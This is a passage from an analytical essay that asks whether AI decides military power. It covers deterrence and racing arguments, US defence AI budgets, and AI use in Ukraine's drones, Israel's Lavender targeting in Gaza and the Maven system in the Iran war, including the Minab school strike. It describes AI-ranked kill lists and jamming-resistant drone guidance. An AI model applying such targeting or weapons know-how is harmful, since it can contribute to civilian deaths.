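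Finally, a country that expected to be dominated would try to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who think AI could be decisive, predict that any state making an open bid for a monopoly would face sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil the training of its models to missile strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI states. The threat of sabotage deters a bid only if rivals would notice it in time and risk a war to stop it, and they might miss one that relied mainly on better algorithms.

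Believers and sceptics disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress. If AI research continues to advance in steps that competitors can follow, theft, imitation and the slowness of armies will probably prevent any lasting monopoly. If AI speeds up its own development enough to make a lead of months equivalent to one of many years, those obstacles may not prevent a monopoly in time. Past technologies are a poor guide to which will happen, because none of them could research its own successor.

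### How fear and interest sustain the belief

Governments take much of their evidence for AI's importance from each other. In 2017 China's State Council justified its AI plan partly by what developed countries were doing. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), a senior US official, supported his own warning with a Chinese defence executive's claim that AI would be the "brain" of future warfare. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Each side can learn from the other's statements only if they rest on independent evidence of what AI can do. If they rest on what the other side has said, both governments can become more confident without learning anything about the technology.

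Fear can also make racing seem sensible to a government that would prefer not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a game between two countries, using points that only rank the outcomes. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. The scores are based on the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. In 2025, they also did not think that a true race to AGI had begun.

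A government may act on the belief long before anyone knows whether it is true. Mitre warned that perceptions of what AGI could do might become as important as the technology itself. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, considers whether the greatest danger might come in the ambiguous period before AGI exists.

Officials have their own institutional reasons to believe that AI will decide military power. The Department of War's memo orders a review of funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and ties future spending on AI systems largely to measures of how much people use them and what they contribute to missions. An officer who doubts a system still has a reason to use it, and the usage figures will then look like demand. Contractors noticed the opportunity quickly. Within weeks, Holland &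 Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, explained what the agenda meant for companies.

AI companies benefit too. OpenAI has argued that some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, would harm America's chances against China. Some of the case's most prominent advocates also have money at stake. Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded a company that makes military drones. His co-author Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which had Pentagon contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage". He later started an investment fund focused on AI.

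None of this shows that they are wrong. People who expect a technology to transform the world tend to invest in it or work on it, so a financial stake is often a sign of sincere belief. Those who know advanced AI best mostly work for the companies that sell it, so ignoring everyone with a stake would mean ignoring much of the expertise. But because of that stake, their statements alone prove little. Many opponents of the race also assume that AI will be immensely powerful. Their warnings that it could escape human control or give a dictator lasting power would make little sense otherwise.

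## Does defence spending match what is said about AI?

Spending is a better test of belief than official statements, because a ministry with a fixed budget must give up one thing to buy another. If American leaders expect AI to determine who wins wars, they should be willing to buy fewer ships or aircraft to pay for it.

A decisive weapon may be fairly cheap, so a small share of the defence budget for AI would not prove that generals think little of it. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the cost of America's nuclear forces at $71.4 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That is about 5 per cent of the $1,450 billion the department asked for, and few people doubt that nuclear weapons are decisive. Changes in AI spending from year to year are better evidence than its share of the budget, and so are the choices a government makes when it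 cannot afford everything.

The president requests funds, Congress approves them, and the department then commits them by signing contracts. For AI, the amounts at each stage have been very different.

### What the budget lines count

In March 2024 the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, the same as in its plan for the year before, according to C4ISRNet (2024). For 2020 to 2022 it had requested a little under $1 billion a year. When DefenseScoop (2024) asked which programmes the $1.8 billion covered, officials could not immediately list them. The comptroller, Mike McCord, told reporters that a breakdown was hard to produce because AI was part of so many things.

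Deltek's market analysis *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* uses a broader definition. Its keyword search of the same year's budget documents found $20.9 billion of programmes related to AI and machine learning, nearly twelve times the official figure. A keyword search can count the whole cost of a programme in which AI plays a small part, so the true amount probably lay between the two figures. Deltek's total rose by only $25 million from 2024 to 2025, and the 2025 figure was $2.4 billion lower than what Congress had approved for 2023. On either definition, spending on AI was flat in the years when the AI commission had wanted the armed forces to prepare for AI-enabled war.

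"Autonomy" is a separate spending category from AI and measures something different. The Pentagon first presented it as its own category in the request for fiscal 2026, according to an official cited in Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Of the $13.4 billion requested, $9.4 billion was for aerial vehicles, including remotely operated ones. The total therefore includes drones that a pilot flies by radio, even if they contain no AI, and may leave out a program that searches satellite pictures. Sherman (2025) found in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that the money was spread across 348 budget lines.

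The department also changed its AI budget line for fiscal 2027. The line now includes the command network meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, and nearly four-fifths of the money in it would pay for computing centres.

The table divides each amount by the total defence request or bill for that year. The 2024 total is an estimate calculated from Shephard Media's *US Pentagon to reduce investments in main acquisition programmes over FY2025*, which gives the 2025 request as $849.8 billion, an increase of 1 per cent. The 2026 request comes from the Department of Defense.

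| Fiscal year | Stage | What the line covers | Share of the total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Request | AI | 1.8 ÷ 841 = 0.2% |
| 2025 | Request | AI | 1.8 ÷ 849.8 = 0.2% |
| 2026 | Request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 ÷ 961.6 = 1.4% |
| 2026 | Voted | The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group only | 0.226 ÷ 1,009.1 = 0.02% |
| 2027 | Request | AI and the command network | 58.5 ÷ 1,450 = 4.0% |
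| 2027 | Request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 ÷ 1,450 = 3.7% |
| 2027 | Senate committee's bill | Drones and defences against drones | 6.2 ÷ 1,072.7 = 0.6% |

American leaders' funding requests for AI now come much closer to matching what they say about it. The two lines in the 2027 request come to almost 8 per cent of the budget. Congress has not approved nearly that much, and by late November 2026 it looked unlikely to.

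### The 2027 request

The most striking increase was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office set up to speed the mass production of drones. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls this apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Part of the increase is relabelling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all the department's work on unmanned systems, much of which had previously come under other headings. The autonomy line is a fairer measure of the growth. It rose about fourfold, from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion.

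Much of the drone money would not go on AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides a $53.6 billion package called Drone Dominance into five parts. The largest, $16.9 billion, would buy drones. Another $14.4 billion would pay for defences against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. The software and controls that let drones work together would get $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the package.

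The department also sought nearly all the new money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget measure by a simple majority. This included the whole Drone Dominance package and the $46.0 billion for AI computing centres. Without reconciliation, the autonomy request falls to $14.8 billion out of $1,100 billion, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as the year before. The AI line falls to $12.5 billion at most, or 1.1 per cent. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon had asked for $1.8 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for the command network, together about 0.4 per cent, so AI's share of the ordinary budget has still roughly tripled if the department counted the same way both times.

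The reconciliation bill was in trouble well before the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In July, House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence, against the $350 billion that President Trump wanted (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). He added that if a smaller bill passed, it would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

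### What Congress chose instead

Congress had not passed a 2027 defence appropriation when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request, but the committees' bills show what legislators wanted. The House Appropriations Committee offered the autonomous warfare group $1 billion. The Senate committee offered more, and its choices are more informative because it had to decide which parts of the reconciliation request to move into the ordinary budget. It moved nearly $69 billion.

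The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives $40.6 billion to new multi-year contracts for missiles and other munitions, compared with the $43.4 billion the department had sought through reconciliation. It moves $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, a little under half of the roughly $13 billion the department had wanted through reconciliation. It adds $5 billion for drones and defences against them, less than a tenth of the $53.6 billion package. With another $9.4 billion for missile defence, these items account for most of the $69 billion, leaving room for at most a small part of the $46 billion for AI computing.

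Senators could believe in the Pentagon's AI strategy and still hesitate to give a small office more than 200 times its previous budget. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that the armed forces were too slow to buy innovative technology, and objected to paying for lasting programmes with one-off sums. It also pointed out that, almost a year after receiving reconciliation money from Congress in 2025, the department had committed only half of it.

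The Senate bill would nevertheless give much more money to one crewed aircraft, the F-35, than to drones. The F-35 would receive $11.1 billion for purchases, modifications and upkeep and $2.9 billion for development, more than twice the $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone work. About $4.1 billion of the F-35 money that the committee moved from the reconciliation request would buy 25 fighters.

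The comparison was very different in the department's own request, where the computing centres alone would cost nearly three times as much as the Columbia-class submarine programme ($16.2 billion) and more than seven times as much as the B-21 bomber ($6.1 billion). But officials were not offering to give up submarines or bombers for AI. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) also proposed 46 per cent more for buying ships, 26 per cent more for air power, and 85 F-35s instead of the 47 bought the year before. Because the department asked for more of nearly everything, its request shows what it wanted but not what it would sacrifice for AI.

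### China and Britain

China publishes no AI line in its defence budget, so researchers have to work from procurement records. A CSET study of public contract notices from 2020 estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, or about 1 per cent of China's official defence budget. The estimate is uncertain because secret purchases do not appear in public notices, the official budget leaves out some military spending, and a yuan buys more engineering in China than the exchange rate suggests. It also predates today's AI models. Still, it suggests that in 2020 China, like the United States, was spending far less on military AI than one would expect from its officers' language about a new kind of war.

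Britain made a more specific promise alongside its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, committing more than £1 billion to a "digital targeting web" that is meant to use AI to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. Spread over two years, that is a little under 1 per cent of an annual defence budget of roughly £60 billion. The review also reserved a tenth of the equipment budget for novel technologies of every kind. Total spending on AI must be higher than spending on the targeting web alone, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

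### Explaining the gap

The $1.8 billion requests of 2024 and 2025 may have been small because software costs little to copy, so an army could get a lot of AI for little money. That does not explain the request for 2027, when the department sought $46 billion of its own computing power. Officials no longer budget as if AI were cheap, although most of what they want to buy is hardware.

Private companies also pay for most of the development, which is the explanation the figures support most clearly. Under the 2027 request, the department would spend $2.2 billion on AI research and $6.8 billion on adopting existing AI, some of it commercial, in its systems and offices. It already gives staff access to models from the leading American companies through a platform called GenAI.mil. Because the government can buy access to a model without paying the full cost of developing it, the defence budget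 understates how much AI the armed forces expect to use.

Secret spending is much harder to assess. The reconciliation request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", with the details classified. Other secret programmes may include AI without being labelled as such, and it is impossible to tell from public documents how many do.

Slow procurement has held back drones. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By 2025 it was "limping along" without steady funding or a permanent home, according to Defense One (2026), and the department folded it into the autonomous warfare group. But slow procurement mainly explains why money approved by Congress is slow to turn into weapons. It explains small budget requests less well, because officials write those before any contract can be late.

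The budget's preference for existing programmes is clearest in Congress, where senators added a second destroyer and eight transport aircraft for the Air National Guard. Many reformers blame the armed services for protecting the ships and aircraft around which officers build their careers, but a budget cannot show whether the services lobbied for these additions. When the Army had to make cuts, it cut both crewed and uncrewed equipment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the 2026 request ended the M10 Booker, a crewed armoured vehicle, as well as the Robotic Combat Vehicle and the Army's purchases of Gray Eagle drones.

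The remaining possibility is that officials believe less than they say. The best evidence is from fiscal 2025, when a legal cap on spending forced the Pentagon to choose between priorities. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the department had emphasised near-term readiness and its people, and it left AI spending where it was. The department probably thought AI was useful and promising, but did not treat it as decisive in the next war. The current leadership has asked for about $100 billion in new money for AI and drones, so it is harder to accuse of insincerity. It put that money in the part of the budget that Congress was least likely to pass, but it did the same with most of its munitions contracts and almost all of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. The placement is therefore weak evidence of how highly it rated AI.

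Hegseth's department has not yet had to make the kind of choice that Hicks described, but it may have to soon. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee has talked of capping defence spending at $1 trillion. Under such a cap, the department would have to cut something else to build its AI computing centres.

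## What has AI changed on the battlefield in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran?

By late 2026 armed forces had used AI heavily in three wars. Ukrainian and Russian troops use it to steer some of their drones, Israeli intelligence officers used it to find people and buildings to bomb in Gaza, and American officers used it to plan air strikes on Iran. Commanders and manufacturers have called the results revolutionary, but that word can refer to anything from saving an analyst a few hours to defeating a country.

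Claims about AI's effect on a war can be roughly sorted into four levels. At the first, AI lets soldiers do a task faster or better. At the second, it lets them win a battle they would otherwise have lost. At the third, it changes a campaign, such as months of attacks on an enemy's fuel supply. At the fourth, it decides the war. An effect at one level can easily fail to reach the next, since gunners who fire twice as fast gain little if they run out of shells. The belief that AI is decisive concerns only the fourth level, though a government might well refuse to give up a weapon that only changed a campaign.

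### How machine vision steers a drone

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and crashes into the target with an explosive on board. Its weakness is the radio link, which a jammer can drown out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with dozens of soldiers and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable vehicles. They work within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the video may arrive two or three seconds late, in which time a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour travels up to 50 metres.

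Machine vision lets the drone finish the flight without its pilot. The pilot finds the target on the video, marks it and flips a switch while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, often about a kilometre away. One algorithm then follows the target from frame toframe, and another controls the flight. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the view changes. All the computing happens on the drone, so it no longer needs the radio link that the jammer blocks. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with the camera and computer for about $50 to $100.

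The drone will probably hit the tank, though not necessarily where the armour is thinnest. A person has chosen the target, so this kind of drone is not an autonomous weapon.

It is hard to say how much the software improves a drone's chances of hitting its target, because the published hit rates are people's estimates and they differ even for drones without AI. Some come from CSIS's interviews. The Christian Science Monitor repeats figures that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in July 2024, and Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) summarises an article from Forbes magazine.

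| Guidance | Missions that hit | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| New pilot, no AI | As low as 10% | Ukrainian official, 2024 |
| Most units, no AI | 30–50% | Ukrainian official, 2024 |
| Most cheap drones, no AI | 10–15% | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilot, no AI | 30–50% | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| AI in the final approach | About 80% | Ukrainian official's forecast, 2024 |
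| AI in the final approach | 80% | Developers' claim, 2025 |
| AI in the final approach | 70–80% | Officers and companies interviewed by CSIS |

AI multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 8, depending on which rows one compares. CSIS puts the figure at three to four, and reports that an attack often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The gain over a skilled pilot is much smaller than the gain over a beginner, so the software partly replaces skill. That is very valuable to an army short of trained people, since soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in less than a day.

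None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. The official predicted about 80 per cent before Ukraine had bought many such drones, and developers later claimed the same figure. The forecast may have been good, or people may have just repeated it. A National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology told Forbes that his results were mixed, and the magazine judged human pilots still superior. But a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that without the software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

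Few drones carried the software at first. According to Breaking Defense, Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and only 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent, definitely had AI guidance. The number has since grown considerably. NORDA Dynamics, one of several manufacturers, had delivered more than 50,000 modules by early 2026, but Ukraine and Russia were each making several million drones a year, and the share that carries AI is now unclear. Trench Art, a website on military affairs, describes AI guidance as widely adopted and the jamming problem as largely solved. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, was much more sceptical.

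Drones with AI could matter even if they made up a modest share of all drones. Suppose that one in eight ordinary drones hits its target, compared with three in four drones with AI. At the 2024 share, drones with AI would have made about 3 per cent of all hits. If a tenth of all drones had AI, they would make about 40 per cent of hits.

In the spring of 2026 a National Guard programmer described the technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning that software could track a target or steer a drone but did not run the whole attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs could by then find, select and strike targets without an operator. Those designs are autonomous weapons, but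 it is unclear whether any of the drones over Kyiv chose its own target.

### Separating AI from cheap drones

Cheap drones have greatly changed how armies fight, mostly without AI, though people often credit AI with the change. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones accounted for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). According to Forbes, by March 2025 FPV drones were destroying roughly twice as much enemy equipment as all other weapons combined. At that time, nearly all of them needed a pilot until impact.

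Ukraine has won a small battle using unmanned machines that AI did not control. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. They destroyed the positions, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. Soldiers operated all of the machines by remote control, according to CSIS.

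Drones can also avoid jamming without AI by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those the Ukrainian National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits where a drone can fly, but within its reach it serves much the same purpose as the guidance software. Armies that gave up autonomous attack drones would therefore still have at least one substitute that works under heavy jamming.

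AI is harder to replace on long flights. Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia fly too far to use a cable, and they have to cross a belt of jammers some 60 kilometres wide, where satellite navigation is unreliable. An onboard computer works out where the drone is by matching roads, rivers and other features in the camera's view to stored satellite pictures, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains. One of these drones, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries.

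Of the uses of AI in Ukraine, those attacks are the most likely to have affected a whole campaign, though part of the credit belongs to the people who plan them. A Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he received 15 to 20 pages of instructions for each mission, and a typical long-range route has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences. In early 2025 operators still flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand. By June 2026, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, software could take over that stage as well.

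Both Ukraine and Russia have had whatever advantage AI gives. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has picked it. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because Russia can copy new hardware within weeks. If both armies acquire the same guidance at about the same time, each will hit more of the other's vehicles, but the front line may hardly move.

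### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli aircraft could attack almost any building because Hamas had no real air defences, but decades of surveillance had produced far more data than Israeli analysts could read. In a book published under a pen name in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

Israel developed software to get past this bottleneck. A program called the Gospel marks buildings that it links to militants, and another called Lavender marks people. The most detailed account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Programmers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members.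 The book by Unit 8200's commander mentions evidence such a program could use, including frequent changes of phone or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

Before relying on Lavender, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The magazine's sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval for using the lists. One officer spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target had entered his home, and the air force bombed the house, often with his family inside.

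If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number may have been higher, because officers lowered the required score when they ran short of targets, which would have let in weaker matches. Some people who trained and used the program also said the term "Hamas operative" was loose enough to include police officers and civil defence workers.

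The Israeli military denies much of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. It also said that it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, though he too stressed that people made the final decisions.

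Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army may be describing how officers were supposed to use the tools, while the magazine's sources describe how officers actually used them under pressure. That seems plausible, but outsiders cannot check either account without access to the systems, as *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out.

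Israel bombed faster after October 2023 than in its earlier wars in Gaza. *File* (2023), a blogger's table of figures from +972, lists 429 targets a day for the first 35 days, compared with 136 a day in 2021 and 187 in 2012. But the timing makes it hard to attribute the increase simply to AI. According to the 2023 lecture, Israel first used its ranking software in the 2021 operation, when it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. In the first 100 hours of bombing in October 2023, the air force struck 3,600 targets, or about 36 an hour, well before the general approval of Lavender's lists that +972's sources described. The Gospel may have supplied some of those early targets, and Israel had identified others before the war.

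Elliott doubts that anyone could have reviewed targets properly at that pace. He estimates that at most ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have left each about 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer objected in the comments below the article that not every file requires a lawyer's review, and that a war on this scale may produce too many files for lawyers to review them all.

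Israel's policy on targets had changed at least as much as the technology. The magazine's sources said that in earlier wars Israel had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. After Hamas and its allies killed around 1,200 people on 7 October, Israel made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Two sources said that in the first weeks it also accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People made those decisions, but the army could hardly have carried them out without software, because it had never kept track of most junior militants. A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald also links faster target production to looser limits on civilian deaths.

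The longer target list did not bring Israel a quick victory. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel was still fighting almost nine months into the war, when RUSI published an analysis concluding that the army had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

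AI probably made this campaign larger and deadlier. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks. It is unclear whether that helped Israel. A senior officer who had used Lavender told +972 that Israelis were safer in the short term but less secure in the long run, because Hamas could recruit more easily from so many bereaved families.

### Maven and the bombing of Iran

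The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. By 2026 it had become the Maven Smart System, which was made by the American company Palantir and combined satellite pictures, radar signals and intercepted communications in a single display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that it replaced eight or nine separate systems. An officer could select a target on the screen, and the system would suggest which unit should attack it, by what route and with which weapon. Since late 2024 Maven had also included Claude, a general-purpose AI model from the company Anthropic. The combined system could list targets of a given type, rank them by importance and draw up a new list within minutes of processing the damage reports.

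American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*, citing the Washington Post, says AI made this pace possible. One of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* instead attributes the pace to a long-standing target list kept by Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East.

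The rest of the campaign fits the second explanation better. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and the White House total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day. CSIS attributes the slower pace to aircraft maintenance and crew rest, and thinks commanders had earlier been sparing with long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It also suspects that planners had used up the original target list and needed time to identify and check new targets. If Maven had turned weeks of planning into minutes, a shortage of targets should have been the last thing to slow the bombing. Maven may still have helped pilots strike missile launchers before they moved, or let a smaller staff do the same work.

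Conventional forces (stealth fighters, heavy bombers and older jets) essentially neutralised Iran's air defences and hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Israel had struck almost twice as many targets in its first 100 hours over Gaza in 2023, so the number of targets hit is a poor measure of a force's power.

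Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react". But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By the sixteenth day of the war, Israel reported that 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action. Iran nevertheless kept hitting energy facilities around the Gulf and showed few signs of wanting a ceasefire. The public evidence shows that AI sped up the staff's work, but not whether it changed the campaign.

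### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, including at least 123 children, and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

In March officials told the New York Times that the strike on the Iranian school probably resulted from "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. But in September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including old satellite pictures, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Some retellings simplified these findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter, mentions only AI in its headline but lists the other failures in the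 text.

Other details come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese digest of the American coverage. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

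Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, while David Petraeus, a retired American general, believed that a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both can be true. If the reports are right, people failed to correct an old record, the software recommended the site based on that record, and officers approved the strike partly because they trusted the software to catch old records. Calling this "human error" is accurate but leaves out that the error depended on what people believed about the software.

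It is harder to know whether slower planning would have saved the school. The database entry was wrong with or without Maven, and analysts working by hand might have passed it too. But someone with an hour to spend on the target might have looked at a recent picture. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said an AI error was possible but difficult to establish without knowing what intelligence the system had received. The Pentagon could settle this, but it had not published its inquiry by late October. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the department had also held up a related intelligence review.

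### Judging the three wars together

Nobody has measured how any of these wars would have gone without AI. This would be easiest to test in Ukraine, where drone pilots turn the guidance on with a switch. If the army left it off for a few hundred randomly chosen flights, it would know within weeks how much the software adds. It has good reason not to, since people could die whenever an attack fails. The American air force had no such comparison either when it seeded clouds over Laos.

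Much of the available evidence also comes from people with an interest in the answer. Drone companies that sell the modules supplied part of the evidence for the hit rates in Ukraine. A speaker at a Palantir event argued that cutting the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. That description hardly fits Iran after three weeks of bombing. Critics have to rely on leaks. The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 were anonymous, and some wanted to warn the public about a policy they had come to regret. Armies release footage of drones that hit their targets and have little reason to release footage of the many that miss.

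Those who think AI is important can point to soldiers' actions rather than companies' claims. Ukraine is fighting for survival and cannot afford useless equipment, yet in about two years it has gone from 10,000 drones with AI guidance to far more. If the guidance raises the hit rate from one in eight to three in four, it makes each drone six times as effective for $100 or less. In Gaza and Iran, AI took over work that had limited how fast an air force could find targets. On this view, the main limits on AI's effect have been shortages of modules and bombs, which factories can fix by making more.

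The opposing case is that the wars in Gaza and Iran provide little evidence about whether AI can defeat a capable enemy. Israel and the United States controlled the sky over Gaza and much of Iran, and they could have bombed both heavily without AI. The two armies in Ukraine are more evenly matched, but both have AI, and drones without it had transformed the fighting before AI arrived in any quantity. The side with better AI did not win quickly in any of the three wars.

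The sceptics are right that nothing in these wars suggests AI decided any of them. The believers have a stronger case about its effects on individual tasks and campaigns. AI clearly does some tasks faster or better, and it has probably affected campaigns by helping Ukrainian drones reach Russian refineries and by making the bombing of Gaza more extensive. An army that had seen these effects would be reluctant to give up AI, even if its generals gave no thought to superintelligence.

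These results are much weaker evidence about advanced AI. The software on a Ukrainian drone is a small model that engineers train on a limited set of pictures so that it will run on a cheap chip. It can follow a truck across a field and do little else, so its failure to win the war is no evidence about a system that could plan campaigns or invent weapons. Maven is closer to advanced AI because it included a general-purpose model, but that model mostly sorted and ranked information for officers who already had more targets than they could strike at once. With a far more intelligent model, those officers would still have had too few long-range missiles in March 2026. Such a model could have made a larger difference only by doing something these systems were not used for, such as disabling Iran's launchers through a cyberattack or designing a cheaper missile in time for the war.

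## How often have armed forces overrated new technologies?

People who doubt the claims about AI often point out that officers and ministers have announced many revolutions in warfare, such as weather control, that fell short. They argue that AI may fall short too. Four well-known cases give this argument some support, although the enthusiasts were partly right in each. A fair answer must also count the weapons that officers dismissed and later came to fear.

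### Bombing and civilian morale

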